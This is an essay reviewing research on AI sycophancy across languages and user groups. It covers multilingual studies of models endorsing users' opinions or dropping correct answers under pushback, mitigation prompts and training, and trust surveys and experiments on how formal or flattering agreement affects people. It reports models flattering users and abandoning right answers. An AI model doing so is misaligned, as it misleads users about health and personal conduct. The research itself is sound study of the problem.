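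GPT-4o probably sorted the Arabic replies correctly, since two people checked 50 of them, along with 50 English ones, and agreed with it every time. It is less clear that the replies were sycophantic. The opinion belonged to a friend, and the user might have thought it was nonsense, so the model had little indication of which answer would please the user. Some of the opinions are also reasonable. For example, Claude's agreement that men and women should have equal rights counted towards its total.

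The study also did not test whether the models would agree with the opposite opinion. If a model agrees with both, flattery is much more likely. Without that test, a model that agrees in Arabic that God forbids abortion may be flattering its user, or it may have learned that position from Arabic text and would give it to any user. Aldahlawi and colleagues lean towards a cultural explanation, noting that many of the opinions accepted only in Arabic opposed feminism or abortion.

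Their own results contain a few hints of flattery. In Arabic, GPT-4o mini disagreed with none of the 353 tweets, even though they included opinions on both sides of each topic. A model with firm conservative views would have objected to some of the tweets that opposed those views. In Arabic alone, Claude agreed both that connection to God creates all good and that all religions can be wrong. Those two statements aren't strict opposites, but a model with a settled view of religion would be unlikely to endorse both.

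GPT-4o mini never disagreed in Spanish either, possibly because of faulty prompts. The paper prints only one Spanish prompt, and its translation omits the question asking for the model's stance, leaving only the friend's opinion and the three options. If many Spanish prompts had the same defect, the Spanish figures are very weak evidence of how the model behaves in Spanish.

### Why English comes out both best and worst

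Shah and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as did Pokharel and Agrawal, so the choice of models can't be the only reason their results conflict. The choice of languages explains part of the conflict, because all six that Pokharel and Agrawal tested belong to Shah and colleagues' high-resource group. Qwen can yield more in English than in Japanese and still do worse in Khmer than in either.

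The rest probably comes from the tasks. Shah and colleagues and Aldahlawi and colleagues tested whether a model endorses an opinion when a user first states it. Pokharel and Agrawal tested whether a model drops its own answer when a user objects. People can be prone to one and not the other, and perhaps models can too. The training that shapes how models treat users is mostly in English, and it may make them more likely both to reject dubious opinions and to apologise and reconsider when a user objects. If both effects are weaker in Japanese, Qwen would change its answers less often there without being more honest. This is a guess, but it would explain why English looks safe in the first kind of test and risky in the second.

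*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models correct factual errors, cites Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) as finding that models correct false health queries more often in Hindi than in English, the opposite of what Shah and colleagues' results would suggest. So far no ranking of languages holds across models and tasks, so anyone claiming that AI is more sycophantic in Arabic or Japanese needs to specify the model and the kind of pressure.

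### Users who sound educated

The user's style may matter as much as the language. In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) separated two ways a user can seem authoritative, by stating credentials or by writing in a sophisticated register. They tested openly available models on TruthfulQA questions in English and several variants of Spanish and Portuguese. Some models deferred more to sophisticated wording than to a stated expert role.

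The concern so far has been that formal wording in an answer impresses users, but here the model agrees more with users who write formally. The two effects could reinforce each other. If models also match a user's formality, as they seem to match dialect, then the people who write most formally would receive more false agreement, in the style that sounds most expert. In a diglossic community, these would mostly be people with many years of schooling. Maraia and colleagues did not test a diglossic language, so it is still unknown whether models agree more with users who write in Standard Arabic than with those who write in Egyptian Arabic.

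They also found statistically significant differences among the variants of Spanish and of Portuguese, so a single figure for "Spanish" averages across variants in which the model behaves differently. But each model family was especially likely to yield on certain subjects, and those subjects were much the same across languages. This limits the fourth view because it suggests that some weaknesses belong to the model, whatever the language.

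Studies disagree on whether claims of expertise make models more likely to yield. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, reports that models yield because a user states an opinion, whatever level of expertise the user claims. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) puts the effect of expertise in that study at no more than 4.4%, but argues that the experiment tested descriptions of skill, such as being "able to work independently on common tasks", rather than recognised positions. Anyone can also call themselves an expert. The newer study attributed the wrong answer to a third person with a fitting title, such as a board-certified physician on a medical question, and predicts that models will yield more to people of higher rank when their titles carry real social standing.

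*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) also found that models generally yield more to users who claim relevant expertise. In Mistral 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, claimed expertise raised the basic rate of yielding. In GPT-5.4, it only made yielding rise more steeply as the model's confidence in its answer fell. If GPT-5.4 is less confident in Yoruba than in English, the same claim to be a doctor could therefore win more agreement in Yoruba, even though the model does not treat Yoruba-speaking doctors as more credible.

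Small details of the prompt can also outweigh the effect of language. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it, with the wording unchanged, made all five models yield to the claim more, by up to 9.9 points. Studies that place the claim differently will get different results for that reason alone.

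Sophisticated wording and credentials therefore don't have to produce the same result. In Pokharel and Agrawal's experiment, GPT-5.4 mini yielded most to the curt "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer," which sounded sure but claimed no expertise. It abandoned 39% of its right answers on TruthfulQA after this challenge, and no more than 17% after any other.

### Getting models to hold their ground

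Pokharel and Agrawal also tried four extra instructions intended to reduce yielding, two of which asked the model to reason. One had it think step by step in the user's language, and the other, which they call the English Bridge, had it reason briefly in English before answering. With the English Bridge, the share of right answers that the model abandoned fell by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and test. For GPT-5.4 mini on TruthfulQA, it fell from 21% to 3%. Reasoning in the user's language lowered the share almost as much, by 13 to 33 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasoning rather than from using English.

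Telling the model not to change its answer just because someone disagrees worked for Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini but had little effect on Llama. The last instruction was meant to make the model treat the dispute as somebody else's, but it made Llama yield 14 points more on the exam questions. This isn't surprising, because the model was told that others thought its answer might be wrong and was asked to reconsider. The instruction was really a fifth kind of pressure.

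Holding firm is only good when the model is right. The reasoning instructions also reduced changes away from wrong answers by about 23 points, and many of those changes had been corrections. A user who rightly objects to a wrong answer may therefore find it harder to get the model to correct it. The English Bridge partly avoids this problem by improving the initial answers. Before any pressure, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's average accuracy on the exam questions from 79.5% to 87.8%, though accuracy on TruthfulQA fell slightly.

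Ranaldi and Pucci changed the training instead of the prompt. Their models learned to decide before replying whether to ask the user to clarify, go along with the user, or contradict them. The reward penalised needless questions, needless contradiction, and agreement with misleading hints. On the multilingual exam questions, the share of answers that followed the user's hint fell to between 12% and 15%. Training on English examples carried over to the other languages.

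They then extended part of the training to other languages and checked whether Llama 3 8B chose the same action when asked the same question in two languages. Before training, its choices matched only 15% of the time between English and Swahili, and 34% between English and Italian. After training, the figures were 68% and 88%, so switching from English to Swahili could still change the response nearly a third of the time.

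### How far this covers the newest models

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 25 billion parameters, or from small commercial models released in 2024. Shah and colleagues could not include the leading commercial models because the method needs probabilities that those models don't provide. They reasonably argue that small models are the ones people with poor internet connections can run on their own devices, but many people in Cairo or Tokyo use the large assistants.

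The most relevant evidence comes from *Pushback in a Haystack*, published in October 2026, which tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers first asked each model directly whether a false statement was true, then put the same statement in a request for help from a student preparing for an exam or a professor looking for papers. Comparing the replies shows whether a model that can identify a false statement when asked also challenges it when nobody has asked it to check. The models pushed back in about 65% of their replies to requests for help, and did so less when the claim came from a textbook than when it came from a friend.

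The models objected more openly in some languages than in others. When they objected in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, most of the replies only hinted at the error, for example by calling the claim controversial. Four of the seven models refuted false statements outright less often in those three languages than in English, and five gave the most praise in Hindi. Professors also got fewer open refutations than students. A test that records only whether a model disagreed would miss these differences, although they don't show whether readers notice a hint. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the phrases, and its labels matched those of native speakers least well in Yoruba, so the Yoruba results are the least reliable.

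The newer models also seem to have a version of the English Bridge built in. Where the researchers could see the models' reasoning, over 98% of it was in English whatever the user's language, except in Mistral Small 4. Even so, the final replies evidently aren't equally direct in every language. Starting the reply with "Wait a minute", in English or in the user's language, made models push back more, but they sometimes also objected to true statements.

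GPT-5.5 ran on its low reasoning setting, so the figures may understate its ability, and the most capable models now available are newer than any in these studies. They probably have enough medical knowledge in Arabic or Japanese that gaps in it rarely lead them to agree with false claims about pneumonia. Nobody seems to have measured whether they yield equally often in every language.

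## Fifth view: the difference lies in the speakers, not the language

On the fifth view, some language communities act on false agreement more than others because their speakers bring different expectations to a chatbot, and the language of the answer matters little. Of two readers in Cairo and Berlin, for example, one may have taken a course in using AI and rely on it every day, while the other may have mostly read about its mistakes.

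This is a strong objection to the other views because almost every comparison of two languages also compares two groups of people, who differ in schooling, experience with AI, and how acceptable they find it to question an expert. In places where patients rarely contradict doctors, they may not contradict a chatbot that sounds like one either. A researcher who finds more reliance in Arabic than in German has to rule out these differences between speakers before attributing the result to the language.

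### How much trust varies

Stated trust in AI varies enough to matter. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Their trust score averages how willing people are to rely on AI output, share information with AI systems and trust them generally. The table gives that score for some countries whose languages have come up so far, along with the share of people with any AI training and how well people thought they could use AI.

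| Country | Trust in AI (out of 7) | Had AI training | Self-rated ability to use AI (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 71% | 5.4 |
| India | 5.2 | 64% | 5.5 |
| China | 5.0 | 64% | 5.3 |
| Egypt | 4.9 | 70% | 5.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.6 | 60% | 5.3 |
| Spain | 4.3 | 40% | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 3.9 | 27% | 4.2 |
| United States | 3.8 | 28% | 4.4 |
| France | 3.5 | 24% | 4.2 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 20% | 4.0 |
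| Japan | 3.5 | 21% | 4.1 |

Trust rises with training in this table, and across the whole survey people with AI training or a university degree reported more trust. So education doesn't seem to make people warier of AI, although people who already like AI may be more likely to sign up for courses.

The samples overrepresent educated people in some countries. In Egypt, 82% of respondents had a degree, compared with 31% in Germany. The differences between countries remained when Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, so education alone is unlikely to explain them. But these controls can't correct for the absence of people who never join online survey panels.

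The speed at which these figures change may be their best evidence for the fifth view. In Japan, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024. More recently, Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) called Japan "a case study in AI trust takeoff". The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures don't form a single trend. Still, attitudes evidently changed over four years in which the Japanese language hardly did.

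Morning Consult, a commercial pollster, also found distrust almost entirely in English-speaking developed countries. This seems to conflict with the table, where the French, Germans and Japanese trust AI less than Americans do. Morning Consult tracked trust in brands such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and people may trust a product they use while distrusting AI in general. Opinion may also have changed since early 2025. Either way, a ranking of countries by trust depends on the question and the year.

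### What people say and what they do

Even a perfect survey of trust would be a poor guide to what people do. In an experiment on explanations of AI advice, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on the system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only moderate (*r* = 0.425), with stated reliance accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. Participants who looked at the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust often doesn't lead people to check, however. In the 47-country survey, 54% of people were wary of trusting AI, yet two in three employees reported relying on AI output at work without evaluating it.

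Sycophancy may weaken the link further. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system, and in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less. A user who mistakes pneumonia for a heavy cold may see no reason to check an AI answer that agrees, even if they distrust the system.

Country averages are also a poor predictor of the results of the bilingual study by Rathi and colleagues. France, Germany and Japan all score 3.5 for trust in the survey, which would suggest similar reliance in all three languages, but reliance on strengtheners was much higher in Japanese than in French or German. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because the bilingual volunteers were not typical of those countries.

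Surveys also have a language problem, because Egyptians normally answer in Arabic and Germans in German. Gillespie and colleagues had separate translators turn each version back into English. This check catches mistranslations, but it can't show whether people in both countries mean the same thing by a 5 out of 7.

### Higher trust or a different response to wording

In its simplest form, the fifth view predicts that some groups of people trust chatbots more than others do, whatever the chatbots write. If so, changing the wording should have about the same effect everywhere. *CompanionSim* (2026), which tested reactions to chatbots that behave like companions, found roughly this pattern in four countries. Nigerians gave chatbots higher ratings than people in the other countries, but companion-like behaviour changed ratings by similar amounts in all four.

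A larger experiment found a less consistent pattern, in which more humanlike chatbots increased trust in some countries and may have reduced it in others. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o in their native languages. Some got a version with a human name, emojis, colloquialisms and a varying response speed, while others got one with a robot emoji and a neutral style. The researchers separately varied how warm and sociable the chatbot was. They measured trust with a survey and with a game played for real money.

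So a casual style can affect trust differently in different places. The experiment can't separate the effects of the people and the languages, because each country was tested in its own language. It also varied the casual wording together with the name, emojis and timing. The more humanlike design made no significant difference to how intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed, which are closer to perceived authority than friendliness is.

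### Translated earthquake instructions

A study of emergency messages bears more directly on the danger of false agreement, because some participants approved of fluent but misleading text. Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, had ChatGPT translate Australian earthquake instructions into Chinese and Spanish, then cut the text to 442 words, keeping the passages that had gone wrong. The readers were 62 Chinese-speaking master's students of translation in Melbourne and 55 Spanish-speaking undergraduates in Tarragona. They answered questions about what the text told them to do, corrected the translations against the English, and then compared their corrections with ChatGPT's own revision.

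The English text warns people not to use a doorway unless they know it is strong and load-bearing, because many doorways offer no protection. ChatGPT's first Spanish version used *puerta*, "door", and only 44% of the Spanish speakers understood that the warning was about sheltering under a door frame. When ChatGPT revised the translation, it correctly changed the word to "door frame", but 30% of the students who had kept *puerta* called that change unjustified.

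In Chinese, ChatGPT's revision said not to stand in the doorway, which was clearer than before but still ambiguous. Even so, 44% of the Chinese speakers thought it better than their own correction, and another 27% thought it as good. A quarter found it more idiomatic, and only 5% called it misleading or wrong. The researchers suspect that speakers overlooked the imprecision because the revision read fluently.

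On these examples, the Spanish speakers trusted the machine too little and the Chinese speakers trusted it too much. Before the experiment, the Chinese speakers thought ChatGPT would revise translations better than they could, and the Spanish speakers thought it would do worse. Both groups moved towards the middle afterwards. Ayvazyan and colleagues could only guess that a cultural inclination to trust automated translation explained the difference.

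The groups' opposite expectations favour the fifth view a little, since the quality of these particular translations can't have caused them. But the groups differed in country, level of study and training as well as in language. The discussion in Spain also took place two days after a major power cut, while people were still arguing about who was to blame for late flood warnings in Valencia. When asked how large a role ChatGPT should play in revising such messages, the groups gave similar answers.

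### Separating a language from its speakers

Comparing Chinese speakers reading Chinese with Spanish speakers reading Spanish cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of background, however many people take part. This requires a third group that shares a language with one group and a background with the other. In a comparison of Japan and the United States, the third group could be Japanese people who read English well.

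Write *r*(J, ja) for the reliance of Japanese people reading Japanese, *r*(J, en) for the same people reading English, and *r*(A, en) for Americans reading English. Then

*r*(J, ja) − *r*(A, en) = [*r*(J, ja) − *r*(J, en)] + [*r*(J, en) − *r*(A, en)].

The left side is the gap that a simple comparison finds. On the right, the first bracket compares the same people in two languages, and the second compares two groups of speakers reading the same language. With invented figures of 60%, 50% and 45%, the total gap is 15 percentage points, of which 10 are the difference between the languages and 5 are the difference between the groups. If the middle figure were 60%, the whole gap would be the difference between the groups.

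The bilingual study measured the first bracket, so a low opinion of AI in Germany can't explain why the study's German bilinguals relied less on strengtheners in German than in English. This result is the best evidence against the fifth view as a complete explanation. The comparison of robots in Lebanon and the United States measured only the left side of the equation.

Bilinguals' cultural habits may change with the language they are using, though. Someone who learned Japanese at home and English at an American university may read each language with the habits of the place where they learned it, and so defer more to an answer in Japanese. Whether to call that an effect of language or of culture is partly a matter of definition. For a developer it is an effect of language, since switching the answer to English would change what the user does.

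### The same English, judged by two peoples

An older study measured something like the second bracket, but for impressions rather than reliance. In *Perception of Personality and Naturalness through Dialogues by Native Speakers*, Makatchev and Simmons (2011) showed short English dialogues to 166 Americans and 155 native Arabic speakers, mostly from Egypt, Morocco and Jordan. In each, a receptionist greeted a visitor, answered a question, disagreed or apologised. The researchers varied how formal, wordy and hedged the receptionist's lines were, and how closely they echoed the visitor's words. Participants rated either the receptionist's personality or how natural the lines sounded.

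Americans found the formal lines unnatural in greetings, answers and disagreements, but Arabic speakers did not. Arabic speakers, but not Americans, found the receptionist more conscientious when she apologised formally and more open to experience when she disagreed formally. Hedged apologies sounded agreeable only to Americans.

The text was identical for both groups, so its language can't explain these differences. This seems to fit the fifth view, and it suggests that a formal chatbot might put off an American but seem normal to an Egyptian. However, the Arabic speakers may have judged the English text by the conventions of Arabic. Makatchev and Simmons themselves cite evidence that Arabic speakers carry forms of politeness over into English. If that happened here, part of the difference came from Arabic, even though the text was in English. Giving both groups the same text doesn't rule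 this out.

The two groups also pictured slightly different speakers. The instructions described the receptionist as a woman in her early twenties of the participant's own ethnic background, so Americans imagined an American and Egyptians an Egyptian. Each condition used only one wording, so an odd phrase could have produced some of the results. The formal lines relied on polite forms of address and words like "kindly", so they provide little evidence about medical vocabulary. Since nobody rated expertise or acted on an answer, the study gives no estimate of the second bracket for reliance.

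The researchers did handle well the problem that people in different cultures may use a rating scale differently. They compared which version each group ranked higher and whether the scores fell above or below the midpoint, rather than comparing raw scores between the groups. The national trust scores in the table are not adjusted for this problem.

### Reading in a second language

The bilingual design has a different weakness. Most bilinguals read one of their languages less easily than the other, and this can change their judgement whatever the languages are. In *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012), Keysar, Hayakawa and An reported that people using their native language preferred a safe option when outcomes were described as lives saved, but were readier to gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. In a foreign language, this well-known bias largely disappeared. One explanation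 is that a foreign language feels less emotional and so encourages cooler judgement.

The effect does not extend to every kind of judgement. In *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* (2018), Vives, Aparici and Costa found no sign of it in two other biases, including the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome.

How easily people process a statement might also affect whether they believe it. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (2010), Lev-Ari and Keysar found that listeners thought trivia statements less likely to be true when they heard them in a foreign accent, even though the speakers were only passing on someone else's words. Souza and Markman failed to replicate this in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments* (2013). If the original finding is right and also applies to reading, bilinguals would believe an AI answer less in their weaker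 language simply because it takes more effort to read.

Research on false news suggests the opposite. In *People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language* (2023), Muda, Pennycook and colleagues report two experiments in which 570 proficient bilinguals found false headlines more believable in their foreign language. Difficulty alone should have made them less believable. But an earlier study by Fernández-López and Perea, *Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does*, found no difference between first and second languages. The direction of any second-language effect on belief is therefore uncertain, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

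The false-news effect probably played no part in the bilingual study, because participants had no falsehood to detect, but it could matter a great deal in an experiment on false agreement. A general reluctance to rely on a weaker language could explain why the Japanese group relied on markers less in English. But if English was also the German group's weaker language, the same reluctance should have made them rely less on English strengtheners, and they relied on those more than on the German ones. A single second-language effect can't explain both results, although it could have changed their size.

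An early finding about voice assistants shows how easy it is to misread this kind of gap. *Learning Affects Trust* (Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 46 children and parents before a programming workshop. Those who usually spoke to such assistants in their first language rated the correctness of Amazon's Alexa at 4.03 out of 5, against 3.00 for those who used another language. Only 17%, or about eight people, were in the second group, and there was no significant gap after the programming activity. Alexa may also have misrecognised the speech of those eight more often, which would have given them good reason to think it less correct.

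A better design would recruit both Japanese people who have learned English and Americans who have learned Japanese. Suppose that reliance is *L* percentage points higher in Japanese than in English whoever is reading, and *N* points higher in a person's first language than in their second. The difference in reliance between Japanese and English would then be *L* + *N* points for the Japanese group and *L* − *N* for the American group. The average of the two is *L*, because the second-language effect cancels out. If the differences were 10 and 4 points, for example, *L* would be 7 and *N* would be 3. The method works only if *N* is about the same size in both groups, so they would need similar skill in their second languages. It also works if *N* is negative, which is useful because its direction is uncertain.

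### One language in several countries

Researchers can avoid second languages by comparing countries that share a first language. Gillespie and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of this kind for stated trust. Scores in Spain and five Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America fall between 4.0 and 4.4. In Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates they run from 4.6 to 4.9. Germany scores 3.5 and Austria 3.9. Countries with the same language therefore tend to have similar trust scores, as they would if language shaped trust.

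But they also tend to share a region, a history or a level of income, and English-speaking countries don't fit the pattern. Australia scores 3.6 and the United States 3.8, but Nigeria, where English is the official language, scores 5.3, the highest of all 47 countries. Most Nigerians grow up speaking another language, so this isn't a perfect test either, but it does show that countries where English is widely used can have almost any level of trust in AI.

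The same comparison would be more informative if it measured behaviour. Researchers could give people in Madrid, Mexico City and Bogotá the same Spanish text, in which a chatbot wrongly agrees that pneumonia is a heavy cold, and record how many choose to see a doctor. They would need to check that the wording sounds equally natural in each city, because phrasing that is standard in Madrid may sound foreign in Bogotá.

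### What would settle it

The case for language would be strong if both Japanese people who had learned English and Americans who had learned Japanese acted on false agreement more in Japanese than in English. It would be stronger still if the gap depended on the wording, for instance if it appeared with hedged answers but not with plain ones, because a general attitude to AI should affect responses to both.

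This view would have strong support if bilinguals behaved the same way in both languages but Japanese people and Americans still differed when reading the same English answer. If the speakers explain the gap, it should shrink when researchers compare people with similar experience of AI and similar access to a doctor, and it should change over the years as attitudes do. If reliance in Japan rose along with trust while the wording of the answers stayed the same, language would be unlikely to explain the rise.

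## Does formal wording make false agreement more convincing?

In most of the experiments on authoritative wording, people received something new, such as a landmark to visit or an answer to a trivia question. A sycophantic answer agrees with what users already think, so it isn't obvious what expert-sounding wording could add.

### Two arguments about agreement

One argument is that formal wording adds little to false agreement, because people look hard at claims that contradict them and accept claims that match their views. If so, "it's basically a bad cold" should be as convincing as a sentence about self-limiting infections. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined 54 data sets from persuasion experiments and found some support for this. People who were poorly placed to judge a message relied more on the credibility of its source, but only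 if they had no earlier opinion on the subject, and the effect faded quickly. In about half of the data sets, people did have earlier opinions, on subjects like abortion or gun control. But those messages tried to change people's minds, so the evidence doesn't cover a source that agrees with them.

The opposing argument is that people hold many beliefs too loosely to act on them. Someone may think a cough is probably nothing and still plan to call the clinic in the morning. If an AI agrees with them in language that sounds like a doctor's, that could persuade them not to call.

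A simple model shows when each argument holds. Suppose a user believes with probability *p* that the illness needs no doctor, and stays at home if that probability reaches 90%. Let *h* be the chance, in the user's eyes, that the chatbot would agree if the belief were true, and *f* the chance that it would agree if the belief were false. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the chatbot agrees are

new odds = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *h*/*f*.

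A user who thinks the chatbot agrees with everyone expects it to agree as often when the user is wrong (*f*) as when the user is right (*h*), and so learns nothing from its agreement. Formal wording could lower the user's estimate of *f* by making the chatbot seem too expert to be wrong, or by making its agreement look less like flattery.

With invented numbers, suppose *h*/*f* is 2 for the plain answer and 5 for the formal one. A user who starts at 70% moves to 82% after the plain answer and still sees a doctor, but moves to 92% after the formal one and stays at home. The wording changes the outcome only for users who start between about 64% and 82%. Users who start higher stay at home after either answer, and users who start lower see a doctor. The first argument is therefore right about people who are already sure, and the second is right about people who are only leaning towards a belief.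 Which argument matters more depends on how many users of each kind bring false beliefs to a chatbot, which nobody seems to have counted.

### What agreement does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in personal quarrels and found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

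They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, comparing replies that endorsed the user's behaviour with replies that disapproved of it. In two experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts that forum readers had condemned. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. After the chat, those with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to make amends. The gaps were larger in the imagined cases. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had used the endorsing model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants also trusted the endorsing model 6–9% more. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues,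 2025) reported two of the three experiments, with 1,604 people.

These figures don't show how much agreement adds to a belief, because the comparison group heard that they were wrong, and that disapproval could explain some or all of the gap. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a comparison group with no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants faced decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Each participant said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

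The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence, but didn't leave people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

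Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, which in the model above means users set *f* close to *h*. This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but less so about the formal answer on pneumonia. Their chatbot brought people's views closer together when it gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more facts, and an answer that simply endorses a false belief contains neither.

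### When flattery costs trust

An earlier experiment found that sycophancy made people trust a model less. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version designed to agree with their guesses. Everyone had to consult the model on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. In the ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people used the model and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

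The second number is hard to interpret because the sycophantic model repeats the user's guess, so anyone who asked it and then kept their own answer counted as trusting it. Among the people who never saw the correct answers, 16 followed this model on all three questions and so appeared to rely on it, yet nearly all of them called it unreliable or inaccurate.

The difference in tasks explains part of the conflict with Cheng and colleagues' findings. People who ask a chatbot when Napoleon died want a fact, so a model that repeats their own guess has clearly failed. People who ask about a quarrel may want support as much as a verdict, and there is no correct answer to check the reply against.

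Half of Carro's participants also learned the right answer after each question. In the sycophantic group, reported trust fell significantly among participants who learned the answers, but not among those who didn't. Being able to check answers seems to matter, although the groups were small. A user who stays at home with pneumonia may find out that the AI was wrong only when the illness gets worse.

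The flattery was also much easier to see. Carro describes the model's agreement as highly exaggerated, and many participants recognised its behaviour as abnormal. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies to personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Ratings rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for the openly sycophantic ones. Both of the conflicting results fit this pattern. Cheng and colleagues compared disapproval with believable endorsement, the range where ratings rise, while Carro compared a normal chatbot with a blatant flatterer, the range where they fall.

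Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar in conversations about policy and in help with emails. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and assigned about 400 people to one version each. The version told to put accuracy first was the most truthful under pressure, scoring 81.9% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 59.6% for the default model, which had no special instructions. But participants trusted it less than the default and found it less respectful than any other version. They did not rate the two versions told to be more sycophantic significantly higher than the default. Users may therefore reward a model more for not challenging them than for praising them.

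*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measured obsequiousness, uncritical agreement and excitement separately. People trusted chatbots less when they found them obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), but trust had almost no relation to how uncritically the chatbot agreed (−0.01 and 0.02). Formal wording usually removes the obsequious tone and can leave the agreement unchanged. But it might also make a chatbot sound less excited, and people trusted chatbots more when they sounded excited (0.24 and 0.25).

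### Tone and agreement together

Two experiments varied tone and agreement separately. In the first, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot either shifted towards the participant's opinion or kept giving both sides, and its tone was either full of compliments or neutral and professional. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

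| Manner | Shifted towards the user | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral and professional | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found an AI that agreed with them less authentic than a balanced one if it also complimented them, but more authentic if it didn't. One participant whose AI agreed without compliments thought it did so because "I was making good points". Sun calls this kind of influence "much harder to detect" in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026).

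This study is the best evidence that a professional tone helps agreement seem sincere, but weaker evidence about what people believe afterwards. After the neutral, agreeing version, 72.9% of participants kept or strengthened their original attitude, compared with 67.9% after the complimentary one. That is a difference of roughly three people, with about 56 in each group. Overall, attitudes did not change significantly. Compliments also raised trust in another way, by making the chatbot seem more like a person.

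Sun and Wang acknowledge that either the missing praise or the formality could have made the neutral version seem authentic, because its instructions were both to avoid praise and to use language "suitable for professional discourse". Participants also saw little difference in praise between the two versions, rating the complimentary one 4.97 for compliments and the neutral one 4.81.

In the second of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people read an endorsing or disapproving reply, written either in GPT-4o's usual neutral prose or in a friendly style. Cheng and colleagues explain in the earlier version of their paper that GPT-4o made the friendly replies by rewriting the same content to sound casual and intimate, like a close friend. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on whether they meant to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect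 of endorsement on either. Endorsement raised belief in the model's integrity less when the reply was friendly. That difference was only just significant, but it points the same way as Sun and Wang's result.

This is evidence against a large effect of formality, but the study could easily have missed a small one. About 200 people would have read the endorsement in each style, and a comparison of that size would detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations only about one time in five. Reliance was higher for standard English than for African American English by that amount. GPT-4o's usual prose is also much less technical than "does not warrant pharmacological intervention", and judging a quarrel over housework doesn't require technical vocabulary.

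The same research contains conflicting clues about authority. In another experiment, participants were told that a reply came from either a person or an AI model. They trusted the supposed person more, but the endorsement swayed them equally in both cases, as the first argument would predict. But endorsement had a stronger effect on people who found the adviser more objective. The first result deserves more weight because participants were randomly assigned a source, whereas people may have rated an adviser as objective because they found its reply convincing.

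Participants also found sycophantic and non-sycophantic models equally objective. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) suggests this is because the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When a user admitted to deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, one model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. That reply is harder to recognise as taking sides than "good for you" would be.

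Other recent work leaves the question open. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave its agreeing, neutral and challenging models the same instructions on tone, which properly isolates the effect of agreement but does not test the effect of formality. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites evidence that a warm style makes people more likely to accept AI answers when they are unsure. If so, a formal answer loses some influence because it is cold, and it might mislead fewer people than a friendly one.

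### What the five views predict

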